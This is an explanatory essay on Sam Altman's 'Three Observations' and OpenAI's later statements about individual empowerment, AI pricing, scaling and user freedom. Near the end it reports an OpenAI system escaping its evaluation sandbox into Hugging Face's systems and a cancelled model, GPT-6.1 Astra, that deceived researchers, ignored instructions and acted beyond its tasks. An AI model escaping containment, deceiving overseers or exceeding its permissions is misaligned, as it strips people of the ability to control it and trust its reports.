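# Individual Empowerment as a Goal for AGI in Sam Altman's "Three Observations"

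## What the essay argues and how OpenAI has restated it

*Three Observations* is a short essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He published it on his personal blog on 9 February 2025. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in many fields. Altman starts from three claims about the economics of AI. He then argues that AGI should give individuals more power, that OpenAI will have to balance this aim against safety, and that the other likely path leads to authoritarian control.

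Altman expressed this aim a decade before the essay. When OpenAI launched in 2015, he told the journalist Steven Levy that AI would develop best if it was "about individual empowerment and making humans better" and free for everyone to use, a remark that Elektor's *OpenAI: Taming Superintelligence by Sharing It* reproduced. "Three Observations" added an economic case for thinking the aim achievable and a warning about the alternative.

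Altman published the essay the day before world leaders and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, and BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025) discussed it in that context. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) discussed it alongside OpenAI's finances. The company was reportedly in talks over a $40 billion funding round and was trying to restructure itself as a for-profit business.

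It is unclear whether these views are Altman's own or OpenAI's. The technology writer M.G. Siegler noted in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that the essay, though posted on a personal blog, seemed to read like an official company post. Altman mostly writes "we", and he thanks three OpenAI researchers, Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry, for reviewing drafts. But he writes "many of us" when he promises users more control, which suggests that some colleagues disagreed. The essay is probably best read as the chief executive's account of where he wanted company policy to go.

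### The definition and the three observations

Altman calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and loosely defines it as a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many ...". OpenAI's 2018 Charter set a higher bar, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's definition leaves out autonomy and requires only human-level ability. In a footnote, he adds that he does not mean to change the definitions that govern OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

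The lower bar fits the future he describes. His main example is a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would not produce big new ideas and would need "lots of human supervision and direction". He then asks the reader to imagine a million of these agents, and the same in every field of knowledge work. He does not specify who would direct the million agents.

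The three observations are these:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly data and compute (computing work).
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises in equal steps, so Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

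The essay's claims about resources and value depend on each other. If intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources required by the same factor. If that factor is ten, three steps require a thousand times the original resources. That is a poor investment unless the value of each step grows faster still, which is the essay's last observation. In symbols, if intelligence is *I* = log *R* for resources *R*, then *R* = *e*^*I*. A value that grows faster than every exponential in *I* will eventually overtake any power of *R*, so the return on resources keeps improving as more are used.

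Altman supports some of the observations better than others. For the first, he points to scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources put into it. For the falling cost, he gives only one example, in which the price per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which AI companies bill) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He offers no evidence for the claim about value, on which the case for further investment rests.

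### From cheap AI to individual empowerment

The rest of the essay is looser, and Altman does not present it as an argument. In logical order, its claims are roughly as follows.

1. AI keeps getting better, and any given level of it keeps getting cheaper. Altman argues for this step, with the observations as his premises.
2. People's will and choices therefore gain leverage. Altman calls AGI "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness" and predicts that individuals will have more impact than ever. This is mostly assertion. He does offer a precedent, the transistor, whose benefits spread through the whole economy while most people forgot the companies that made it. But that is a precedent for widely shared gains, which is a different thing from leverage.
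3. Equality does not follow by itself. Here he argues, briefly, from history: technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average, but it has no built-in tendency to make people more equal. He adds that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up".
4. So people need more control over the technology and wide access to it, at some cost in safety. Altman asserts this. He mentions "open-sourcing more", that is, publishing models for others to run and modify, and accepts that there will be trade-offs, but names none.
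5. The other likely path is one on which authoritarian governments use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. This too is assertion, and it takes up half a sentence.

Altman heavily hedges the sentence that states his conclusion. He first promises never to be reckless and warns that some safety limits will be unpopular, then writes that, "directionally", OpenAI believes "trending more towards individual empowerment is important". This commits the company to a direction but doesn't specify how far it will go, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the commitment.

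There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. If the worry is that owners of capital will gain at the expense of workers, letting users adjust their chatbot does little about it. Altman's own remedies for inequality are instead to push the price of AI down "relentlessly" or to give everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI use. The case for accepting more risk rests mainly on step 5, because a reader who believes that the alternative is a surveillance state will tolerate considerable danger to avoid it. But Altman gives no reason why these are the two likely paths, or why a country could not have both empowered consumers and a watchful government.

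Altman closes with the goal that by 2035 anyone should be able to marshal "the intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone in 2025", with "unlimited genius to direct however they can imagine". Near the start he says more cautiously that in a decade "perhaps" everyone will be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. These claims differ, since a person needs more than thinking power to get something done. Altman himself expects the price of land and luxury goods to rise, perhaps dramatically, while other things get cheap.

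### Four meanings of empowerment

Altman at least gestures at a definition of AGI. He never defines "individual empowerment", and the phrase can mean at least four things.

One is access, which means being able to afford to use an AI system. A teenager whose parents cannot afford a chemistry tutor has access if a free chatbot can explain the homework.

Another is capability, meaning what a person can get done with AI compared with what they could do before. A man who has never kept accounts and now balances the family budget with AI's help has gained capability. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) gives similar household examples and treats "access" and "self empowerment" as separate principles. The company had reason to separate them, because many people have access to AI but get little out of it. It reported that its typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its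 typical user, and it worried about a "capability overhang", a gap between what AI can do and the value most people get from it.

Control over the tool is a separate issue, and it concerns how far users, rather than the developer, decide what the AI will do. A crime novelist who wants a convincing poisoning scene may have a cheap and very capable model that won't write it. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier OpenAI statement, used "empowering" in this sense. The company expected its default settings to be "quite constrained" and planned to make it easy for users to change the AI's behavior.

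The last sense of empowerment is relative power, meaning what a person can do or refuse compared with firms, governments and other people. A tenant fighting a rent increase can use AI to help draft a better letter than she could have written last year. But if the landlord's company runs a stronger model that answers every tenant in the city within a minute, she is no better placed than before, and possibly worse.

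Critics of the essay mostly criticized this last sense. *"Unlimited genius" for all*, a commentary in the technology publication The Decoder, objected that imbalances of power can persist even when nearly everyone has access to enormous intellectual capacity. In *Altman blog on post AGI world*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, one commenter asked what would stop a much more powerful AI from taking the resources of someone with a cheap and friendly one, perhaps by legal means. The commenter added that the plan might work if the public always had the strongest systems, but "that isn't true even now".

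These objections have force because the meaning of "individual empowerment" changes during the argument. Falling prices are evidence about access, the 2035 goal mainly promises capability, and the remark about open-sourcing concerns control over the tool. Individual empowerment is an alternative to authoritarian rule only if it means relative power, since a government can surveil people however productive they are. Altman needs a reason to think that access will lead to relative power, and the essay does not give one.

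### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Altman described a balance between safety and empowerment. That June, his blog post "The Gentle Singularity" (Altman, 2025) instead proposed first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) cheap and widely available. In September he went further, suggesting that society might eventually come to regard access to AI as a fundamental human right.

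In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people want to control it. According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he saw two obvious ways to make sure nobody holds the ring: individual empowerment and keeping the democratic system in control. "Three Observations" had discussed public policy but had not given democratic control equal weight. Two OpenAI statements in the next two months again paired individual empowerment with democratic control.

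The first appeared on 26 April. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five:

- Democratization: OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and democratic processes, not only AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI.
- Empowerment: users should have as much autonomy as OpenAI can reasonably allow.
- Universal prosperity: everyone should share in the gains, through cheap infrastructure and perhaps new economic models.
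- Resilience: OpenAI will work with governments, other companies and the rest of society on the risks that AI brings.
- Adaptability: OpenAI will change its positions as it learns, and will be open about when and why.

Under the empowerment principle, OpenAI will now err on the side of caution where it is uncertain and relax constraints as evidence comes in. The details of what models may do for users are in the company's Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganized in October 2026. A more striking change is in the adaptability principle, where Altman writes that he can imagine periods in which OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In the same sentence he is "quite confident" that universal prosperity will remain important, so of the two, he expects that empowerment might have to give way. In 2025 the approach of AGI was a reason to trend towards empowerment, but this clause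 allows the trend to reverse. He does not specify whether OpenAI would then restrict what users can ask for, which would reduce their control over the tool, or hold back whole models from the public, which would reduce access.

Resilience grows out of iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing successive models early so that society can adapt to each. The company releases a model with certain limits, watches what people do with it and what goes wrong, adjusts, and releases the next. In the essay, Altman gave helping society adapt as a reason for launching products "early and often". In *Our principles*, he traces the strategy to GPT-2, an early language model whose trained parameters OpenAI had been nervous about publishing. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but says it led the company to iterative deployment.

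Iterative deployment is convenient for the argument because releasing a tool both puts it in people's hands and counts as a safety measure. It works best where the harms are small, visible and reversible. The harm in Altman's own example, a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen, would be none of these. For that danger he wants defenses that work against any pathogen, and he adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's "only safety strategy".

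Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the new principles with the 2018 Charter and found that they put less emphasis on AGI and omitted the pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Altman now expects "periods" of collaboration with governments and other developers before OpenAI goes further. TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'* complained that principles ought to be clear, and that these gave the company more room for maneuver. That seems fair, although outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to explain each change.

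In a plan published on 8 June, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named three goals for OpenAI. It wants to automate much of its own AI research, speed up economic growth, and provide every person on Earth with "a personal AGI". Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI to the electrification of rural America, where daily life changed as access spread, if unevenly. They also define resilience as the organizations, systems and individuals that help a society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. They draw a comparison with cars, which became broadly beneficial only once there were seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests.

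They also call for an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, when safety and resilience need time to catch up. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* found that this fits poorly with such ambitious goals. The conflict is mostly with the automated researcher, which is meant to speed up research. A slowdown is compatible with giving everyone a personal AGI and would, if anything, help by giving the public time to catch up with whoever has the best systems.

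The table sorts the main promises in the three texts by the four senses of empowerment.

| Sense | *Three Observations*, February 2025 | *Our principles*, April 2026 | *Built for broad benefit*, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Unlimited genius" for everyone, perhaps through a compute budget | General AI for "as many people as possible" | A personal AGI for everyone on Earth |
| Capability | The thinking power of all humanity in 2025 for each person by 2035 | Users able to complete "increasingly valuable tasks" | Help with medical bills, small businesses, scientific discovery |
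| Control over the tool | More control for users, including more open-sourcing | "Very broad latitude", with caution under uncertainty | Use "in whatever way they choose", within safety and human control |
| Relative power | Concern about capital and labor, and about authoritarian states | Decentralized power and democratic decisions about AI | Power for "many people, companies, communities, and countries" |

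The essay and both later texts promise access to AI, and that promise has become more concrete. Neither later text repeats the essay's commitment to open-source more, which was the most specific part of what it said about control over the tool, though Altman and Pachocki briefly mention "open ecosystems". Relative power, a minor theme in the essay, has become central, and the fear about who might hold it has shifted from authoritarian governments towards a handful of companies. The intended beneficiaries now include companies and countries as well as people, and a gain for a company or a country need not be a gain for any individual in it.

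OpenAI's latest restatement, *People must remain in control of the future*, goes further in that direction. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published it on 30 November 2026, and it starts from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They treat this as equally a reason to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The adjective has changed from "individual" to "human", and much of the concern is now with humanity's control over its own future, which people can only hold collectively. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They did not say where the first threshold should be or who would check.

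## Whether cheaper AI gives individuals more power

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure for those capability thresholds. Researchers who study scaling laws have long used it, so it is a good starting point for testing Altman's first observation, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

### What more computing buys

Before a language model becomes a helpful assistant, its developer trains it to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability it gives to the token that does. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

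Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, often close to *L* = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*). Here *C* is compute, *L*₀ is a floor set by the unpredictability of text, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. If *b* is 0.05, roughly the value in the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, that proportion is about 11%. Altman's claim that each equal step requires multiplying compute by the same factor is therefore well supported, provided that a step means a proportional cut in the loss above the floor.

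Loss is an incomplete measure of a model's intelligence. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of that 2020 paper, is now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to write code or solve science problems by rewarding successful attempts. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

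The same thing happened over a longer period. In OpenAI's figures, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress between those models came from later training and the move to reasoning models. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Some of that speedup may be an artifact, since OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code.

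Jakub Pachocki, who came up with the yardstick, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He may be right about where the ability comes from, but users get the harnessed model, and the loss curve did not indicate what o3 would be able to do.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research in which benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of the compute used to run a finished model, then flatten out as they approach 100%. Altman's logarithmic formula is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for test scores in the middle of the range, but it does not show whether ten more points are worth the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

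Taken alone, this observation is fairly good news for individuals' relative power. If a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same amount of intelligence. A firm that spends a million times as much as its customer is then only six of those increments ahead.

### How fast prices fall

Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold every year. He compares this with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and gives its rate as a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about five years, compared with the one year Altman gives for AI.

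Altman's evidence was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a figure OpenAI repeated in a submission to the US government. The figure does not match the two models' prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) records the list prices for input, the text a user sends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, blends input prices with the higher prices for the model's output. Both sources' prices are in dollars per million tokens.

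| Model | Release | Input price (Du) | Blended price (Epoch AI) | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $37.50 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $7.50 | 5- to 6-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.26 | 144- to 200-fold |

The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model that OpenAI released two months after GPT-4o. Even so, the small model was a fair substitute for GPT-4 in many uses. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with GPT-4's 23%, and people comparing chatbot answers preferred it to GPT-4. But it scored below GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Altman's example supports a price drop of about 40-fold a year if the small model counts as equivalent to GPT-4, and about fourfold if it does not.

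Better measurements track the price of a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI took scores that particular models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest later model to match each one. Through February 2025, that price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

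Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, measured the cost of running a whole test rather than the price per token, because reasoning models produce so much working before they answer that cheap tokens can add up to an expensive answer. Using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, they found that the cost of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, which puts Altman's tenfold at the top of their range. The rate varied widely. On the science questions, the price of the highest band of performance fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. For software engineering, they had too few models to rule out that the price hadn't fallen at all.

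They also found that the cost of running the benchmarks had stayed flat or gone up, because developers had spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. Du found a similar pattern in the prices sellers charge. The price of cheap models halved about every 13 months, while the price of flagship models showed no clear trend. Du's method exaggerates this contrast because it defines a flagship as a model costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship whose price falls below that drops out of the category. But prices did vary widely in March 2026, when the most expensive model cost $150 per million input tokens and the cheapest cost one cent.

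Last year's AI gets cheap quickly, but the best current AI stays expensive. This delay hardly matters for access, since a student whose AI chemistry tutor is a year out of date still has a good one. The delay can also be short. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, which had opened the market for reasoning models only months before. Delay matters more for relative power. Someone fighting a lawsuit or defending a computer network against attack needs AI as good as the other side's as soon as the other side has it.

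### Whether value outruns cost

The third observation, that the value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially", decides whether falling prices narrow the gap between a person and a firm.

If the value of AI grows faster than any exponential function of its intelligence, the return on spending keeps improving and an investor never has a reason to stop. Ordinary exponential growth would not guarantee this. For example, if intelligence is *I* = ln *R*, where *R* is the resources spent, and value is *V* = *e*^(*I*/2), then value equals the square root of *R*, and spending a hundred times as much brings only ten times the value.

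Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made two objections when the essay appeared. One was that "linear" intelligence is hard to define. A simple example supports this. Suppose that value is 10^(*I*²/10), which is super-exponential in *I*. If intelligence is measured as *J* = *I*² instead, the same value is 10^(*J*/10), an ordinary exponential. Altman's claim that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence has content only because his first observation fixes the scale. The claim can then be restated without mentioning intelligence, as a claim that value grows faster than any power of the money spent. Altman cites no measurement of that.

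Mowshowitz also objected that many tasks require only a certain level of intelligence, beyond which more does not help. A brilliant bus driver, for example, gets passengers home no sooner than a competent one. He granted that other tasks may well have super-exponential returns once an AI passes the necessary thresholds. Altman's formula does not distinguish between these two kinds of task.

The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. Let *I* be the base-10 logarithm of the compute that someone can buy, and let *V* = 10^(*I*²/10). A person starts at *I* = 2, and a firm with a million times her budget starts at *I* = 8. Prices then fall tenfold a year for two years, which raises *I* to 4 for the person and 10 for the firm.

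| | Person | Firm | Firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | *I* = 2, *V* ≈ 2.5 | *I* = 8, *V* ≈ 2.5 million | 1 million times |
| Two years later | *I* = 4, *V* ≈ 40 | *I* = 10, *V* = 10 billion | About 250 million times |

The person gets about 16 times as much value from the same money as before, which is a large gain in capability. The firm gets about 4,000 times as much as it did before. Both received the same discount, but a step up this curve multiplies value by more for whoever starts higher. The first step multiplies the person's value by about three and the firm's by about 50.

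The result depends on the assumptions that both sides pay the same prices, keep the same dollar budgets and get value from intelligence in the same way, and that the firm puts all its compute into a single very capable system. Real firms spread much of their compute over millions of customers or thousands of routine jobs, which greatly reduces their effective lead.

The result depends on how value rises with intelligence. If value were proportional to compute, the firm's lead would stay at a million however far prices fell. If value stopped rising at *I* = 4, because the task needed no more intelligence than that, she would catch up completely after two years. Cheap AI therefore closes the gap on tasks that need only a limited amount of intelligence. With his third observation, Altman in effect claims that such tasks are not the ones that matter. He uses that observation to justify investment,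 but it works against his conclusion about individuals.

She could also be given more compute. She would need about 200 times her original budget to keep the firm's lead at a million after two years.

### Who gets the compute

That last remedy is close to Altman's "compute budget", an idea he had raised on the All-In podcast in May 2024. He wondered whether the future might look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income". Everyone would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, then a hypothetical future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In a fuller quotation on Slashdot, he adds that each person would "own part of" the productivity. His earlier basic-income experiment used cash, paying more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot.

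The podcast version is more radical than the one in the essay, which proposes only enabling everyone to use a lot of AI. In the podcast version, people could sell their slice, which makes it a form of property. Its value would depend on whether people got a fixed amount of compute or a fixed share of the total, which Altman has not settled. If compute itself got ten times cheaper every year, an amount that sold for $1,000 today would sell for $10 in two years. A share would keep pace with the industry, so it would protect relative power much better, but it would also cost the present owners of the compute much more.

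OpenAI provides a free version of ChatGPT, which it said in January 2026 it supports with advertising. The same statement says that every individual, business and country needs "their own slice of compute", but OpenAI can change how much compute free users get. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at one billion. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) also says that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT reaches people with low incomes, since most of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000.

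Even with access on this scale, some people use AI far more than others. The sevenfold gap in compute between power users and typical users is less than one tenfold step, and much smaller than the gap between a person and a large firm, but it exists among people who all already use the product. OpenAI concludes that power users produce more economically valuable work as a result. The causation could easily run the other way, since people with valuable work to do have more reason to use AI heavily and pay for it.

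In April 2026 the company published a 13-page policy paper, which OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced as "intentionally early and exploratory". Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI imagines a society with, you guessed it, super AI*, listed proposals including higher taxes on capital gains, lower taxes on wages and workplace benefits that people keep when they change employer. According to The Decoder, the paper also puts access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity. Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, had already argued for treating access to AI as a right in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), where he observed that railroads, electricity and the internet had all left deep inequalities.

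In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes a passage from the paper that considerably qualifies the essay's "unlimited genius". It says that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", some of which may need controls for safety. People should have AI that is useful, affordable and private, and that gives them real influence at work, in markets and in politics. This is a sensible standard for access, but it would be hard for a weaker model to give people that influence when the other side may have a stronger one. An article in Tech Policy Press objected that strict controls on the most powerful models and a lively market for weaker ones would also suit OpenAI commercially, since its own models are among the most powerful.

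The proposal that bears most directly on relative power is a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, rather than access to AI. The paper leaves open how to pay for it. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept those shares, it would own about 22% of each such company after ten years. Nothing in "Three Observations" would transfer nearly as much ownership.

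Many readers questioned how far to trust OpenAI's motives (Fortune, 2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, complained that the company was once again casting itself as a responsible steward while facing rising competition and the pressures of a coming stock market listing. The company's follow-up so far consists of 14 research grants, worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, with results due in 2027. When it announced the grants, OpenAI conceded that broad access is "only part of the equation".

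### When employers need fewer people

The Decoder objects that imbalances of power can outlast equal access to intelligence, because good ideas meet resistance from political, economic and cultural institutions. A stronger version of the objection is about work, which gives most people some power over firms and governments because those institutions need them. Workers can strike or quit, and a state that relies on taxing wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated.

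Altman's imagined software agent, which would handle engineering tasks of up to a couple of days, is a test of how soon that might change. METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models have an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now finds it doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The forecast therefore came true on task length in under two years. It is harder to judge whether AI can now do most of a software engineer's work, because the 27-hour figure covers tasks with checkable answers, and an agent that failed half the time would need close supervision, as Altman said his would.

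An agent like this greatly increases what one person can do, since someone who cannot program can now commission software. It also lowers the price that programmers can charge. Two works from 2025 raise a broader version of this worry. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, and that the pressure to do so will weaken as AI replaces that participation. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the result to the "resource curse" of some oil states, whose rulers get their income from oil and so have little reason to invest in their citizens.

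One reply comes from trade theory. Even if AI is better than people at everything, compute spent on one job is not available for another, so it is more efficient to leave people the jobs where AI's advantage is smallest. But this holds only while compute is scarce, and Altman's second observation is that AI is rapidly getting cheaper. Even then, the remaining jobs might not pay well.

Another reply is that people have power that does not come from work. Pensioners do no paid work and are among the most courted voters in many democracies. This is a good objection to the idea that political power simply follows economic usefulness, although today's pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else's labor. Norway is perhaps the better example, because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the money. On this view, a country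 would want its wealth fund and legal protections in place before its workers lose their leverage.

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more useful, and they want it spread widely, which is close to Altman's own hope. They disagree with him about whether low prices will empower individuals. According to the bargaining-power argument, the fall in cost that Altman relies on makes workers replaceable, so people would need a claim on the proceeds, such as shares or enforceable rights, that does not depend on anyone needing their work.

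## How much freedom to give users, and at what risk

A cheap model does little for users if it refuses their requests. In *Three Observations*, Altman accepted that giving users more control, including by open-sourcing more, would involve trade-offs with safety. OpenAI has since had to make several such trade-offs.

### What OpenAI allowed and what it held back

On 12 February 2025, three days after the essay, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) set out a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Most of the Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can override. For example, a user who wants blunt criticism of her business plan can ask for it. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top-level rules,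 such as the ban on detailed instructions for building a bomb.

The update also committed OpenAI to "intellectual freedom", meaning that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. OpenAI argued that AI tools increasingly shape public debate and that progress needs a free exchange of views. Users gained some control over the tool, at least on paper. But developers, who are often companies, rank above them, so a customer talking to an airline's chatbot has only the freedom the airline allows. Users also had little say in the top-level rules. OpenAI had asked about 1,000 people to review its models' behavior and some proposed rules, but admitted that these studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

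Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, give users far more control. Shortly before the essay appeared, Altman admitted that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about open source (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2025 he delayed a planned open-weight release for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the parameters back after releasing them. In August the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in those fields.

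Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models in private, retrain them and strip out their refusals, and OpenAI cannot stop them. This gave users much more control than anything in the Model Spec did. Two days later OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5, but kept the parameters to itself, as it has with its other frontier models, so users who want full control have to use a weaker model. OpenAI has a good safety reason to keep its best models closed, because it can correct a closed model after release and cut off people who abuse it. Keeping them closed also protects its main product.

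That September, Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that adult users should be treated "like adults" and given wide freedom to explore ideas. Fortune (2025) reported that he ruled out helping people build bioweapons and found the cases in between hardest.

By 2026, the more important decisions were about whether and when to release a model. After the Trump administration pressed it to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI at first gave them only to selected partners, then opened them to the public on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that he did not detail them. Most users got access later than they might have, and they cannot tell whether they also lost some control over what the models will do. Altman approved of government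 testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", but a process that ends in undisclosed changes is hard for users to understand.

During an evaluation that summer, an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called this the company's biggest single wake-up call. He also said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it, and that it follows human intent.

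Two weeks later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal alignment tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

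Users lost access to a more capable agent, though they kept GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. They probably did not lose any control over the tool, because an agent that ignores its instructions and opens apps without permission gives its user very little control.

### Which risks Altman would accept

Altman gave his clearest account of the trade-off in an interview with Politico in early October 2026, when asked how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on AI rules. He said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and "people having the agency". He would not give those up for a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, quoted his shortest version of the rule, to "accept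 bounded risks" but not "the really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, reported that Altman calls this a "lighter-touch" approach to regulation and expects some bad things to happen while society "figures out the resilience".

The exception for catastrophes is necessary because the total harm depends on how much damage each bad use does as well as how many there are. If people put AI to a thousand good uses for every bad one, the overall effect is positive as long as the average bad use does less than a thousand times as much harm as the average good use does good. Ordinary scams probably meet that condition, but a pandemic would not.

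The rule is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because OpenAI would need to know in advance which risks are bounded. A model that can find a security flaw in a shop's website may also find one in software that hospitals rely on. OpenAI may learn only afterwards whether a "major hack" belongs with the scams or with the catastrophes. The rule also doesn't account for who bears the risk. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam never agreed to the trade, and she has less agency than before.

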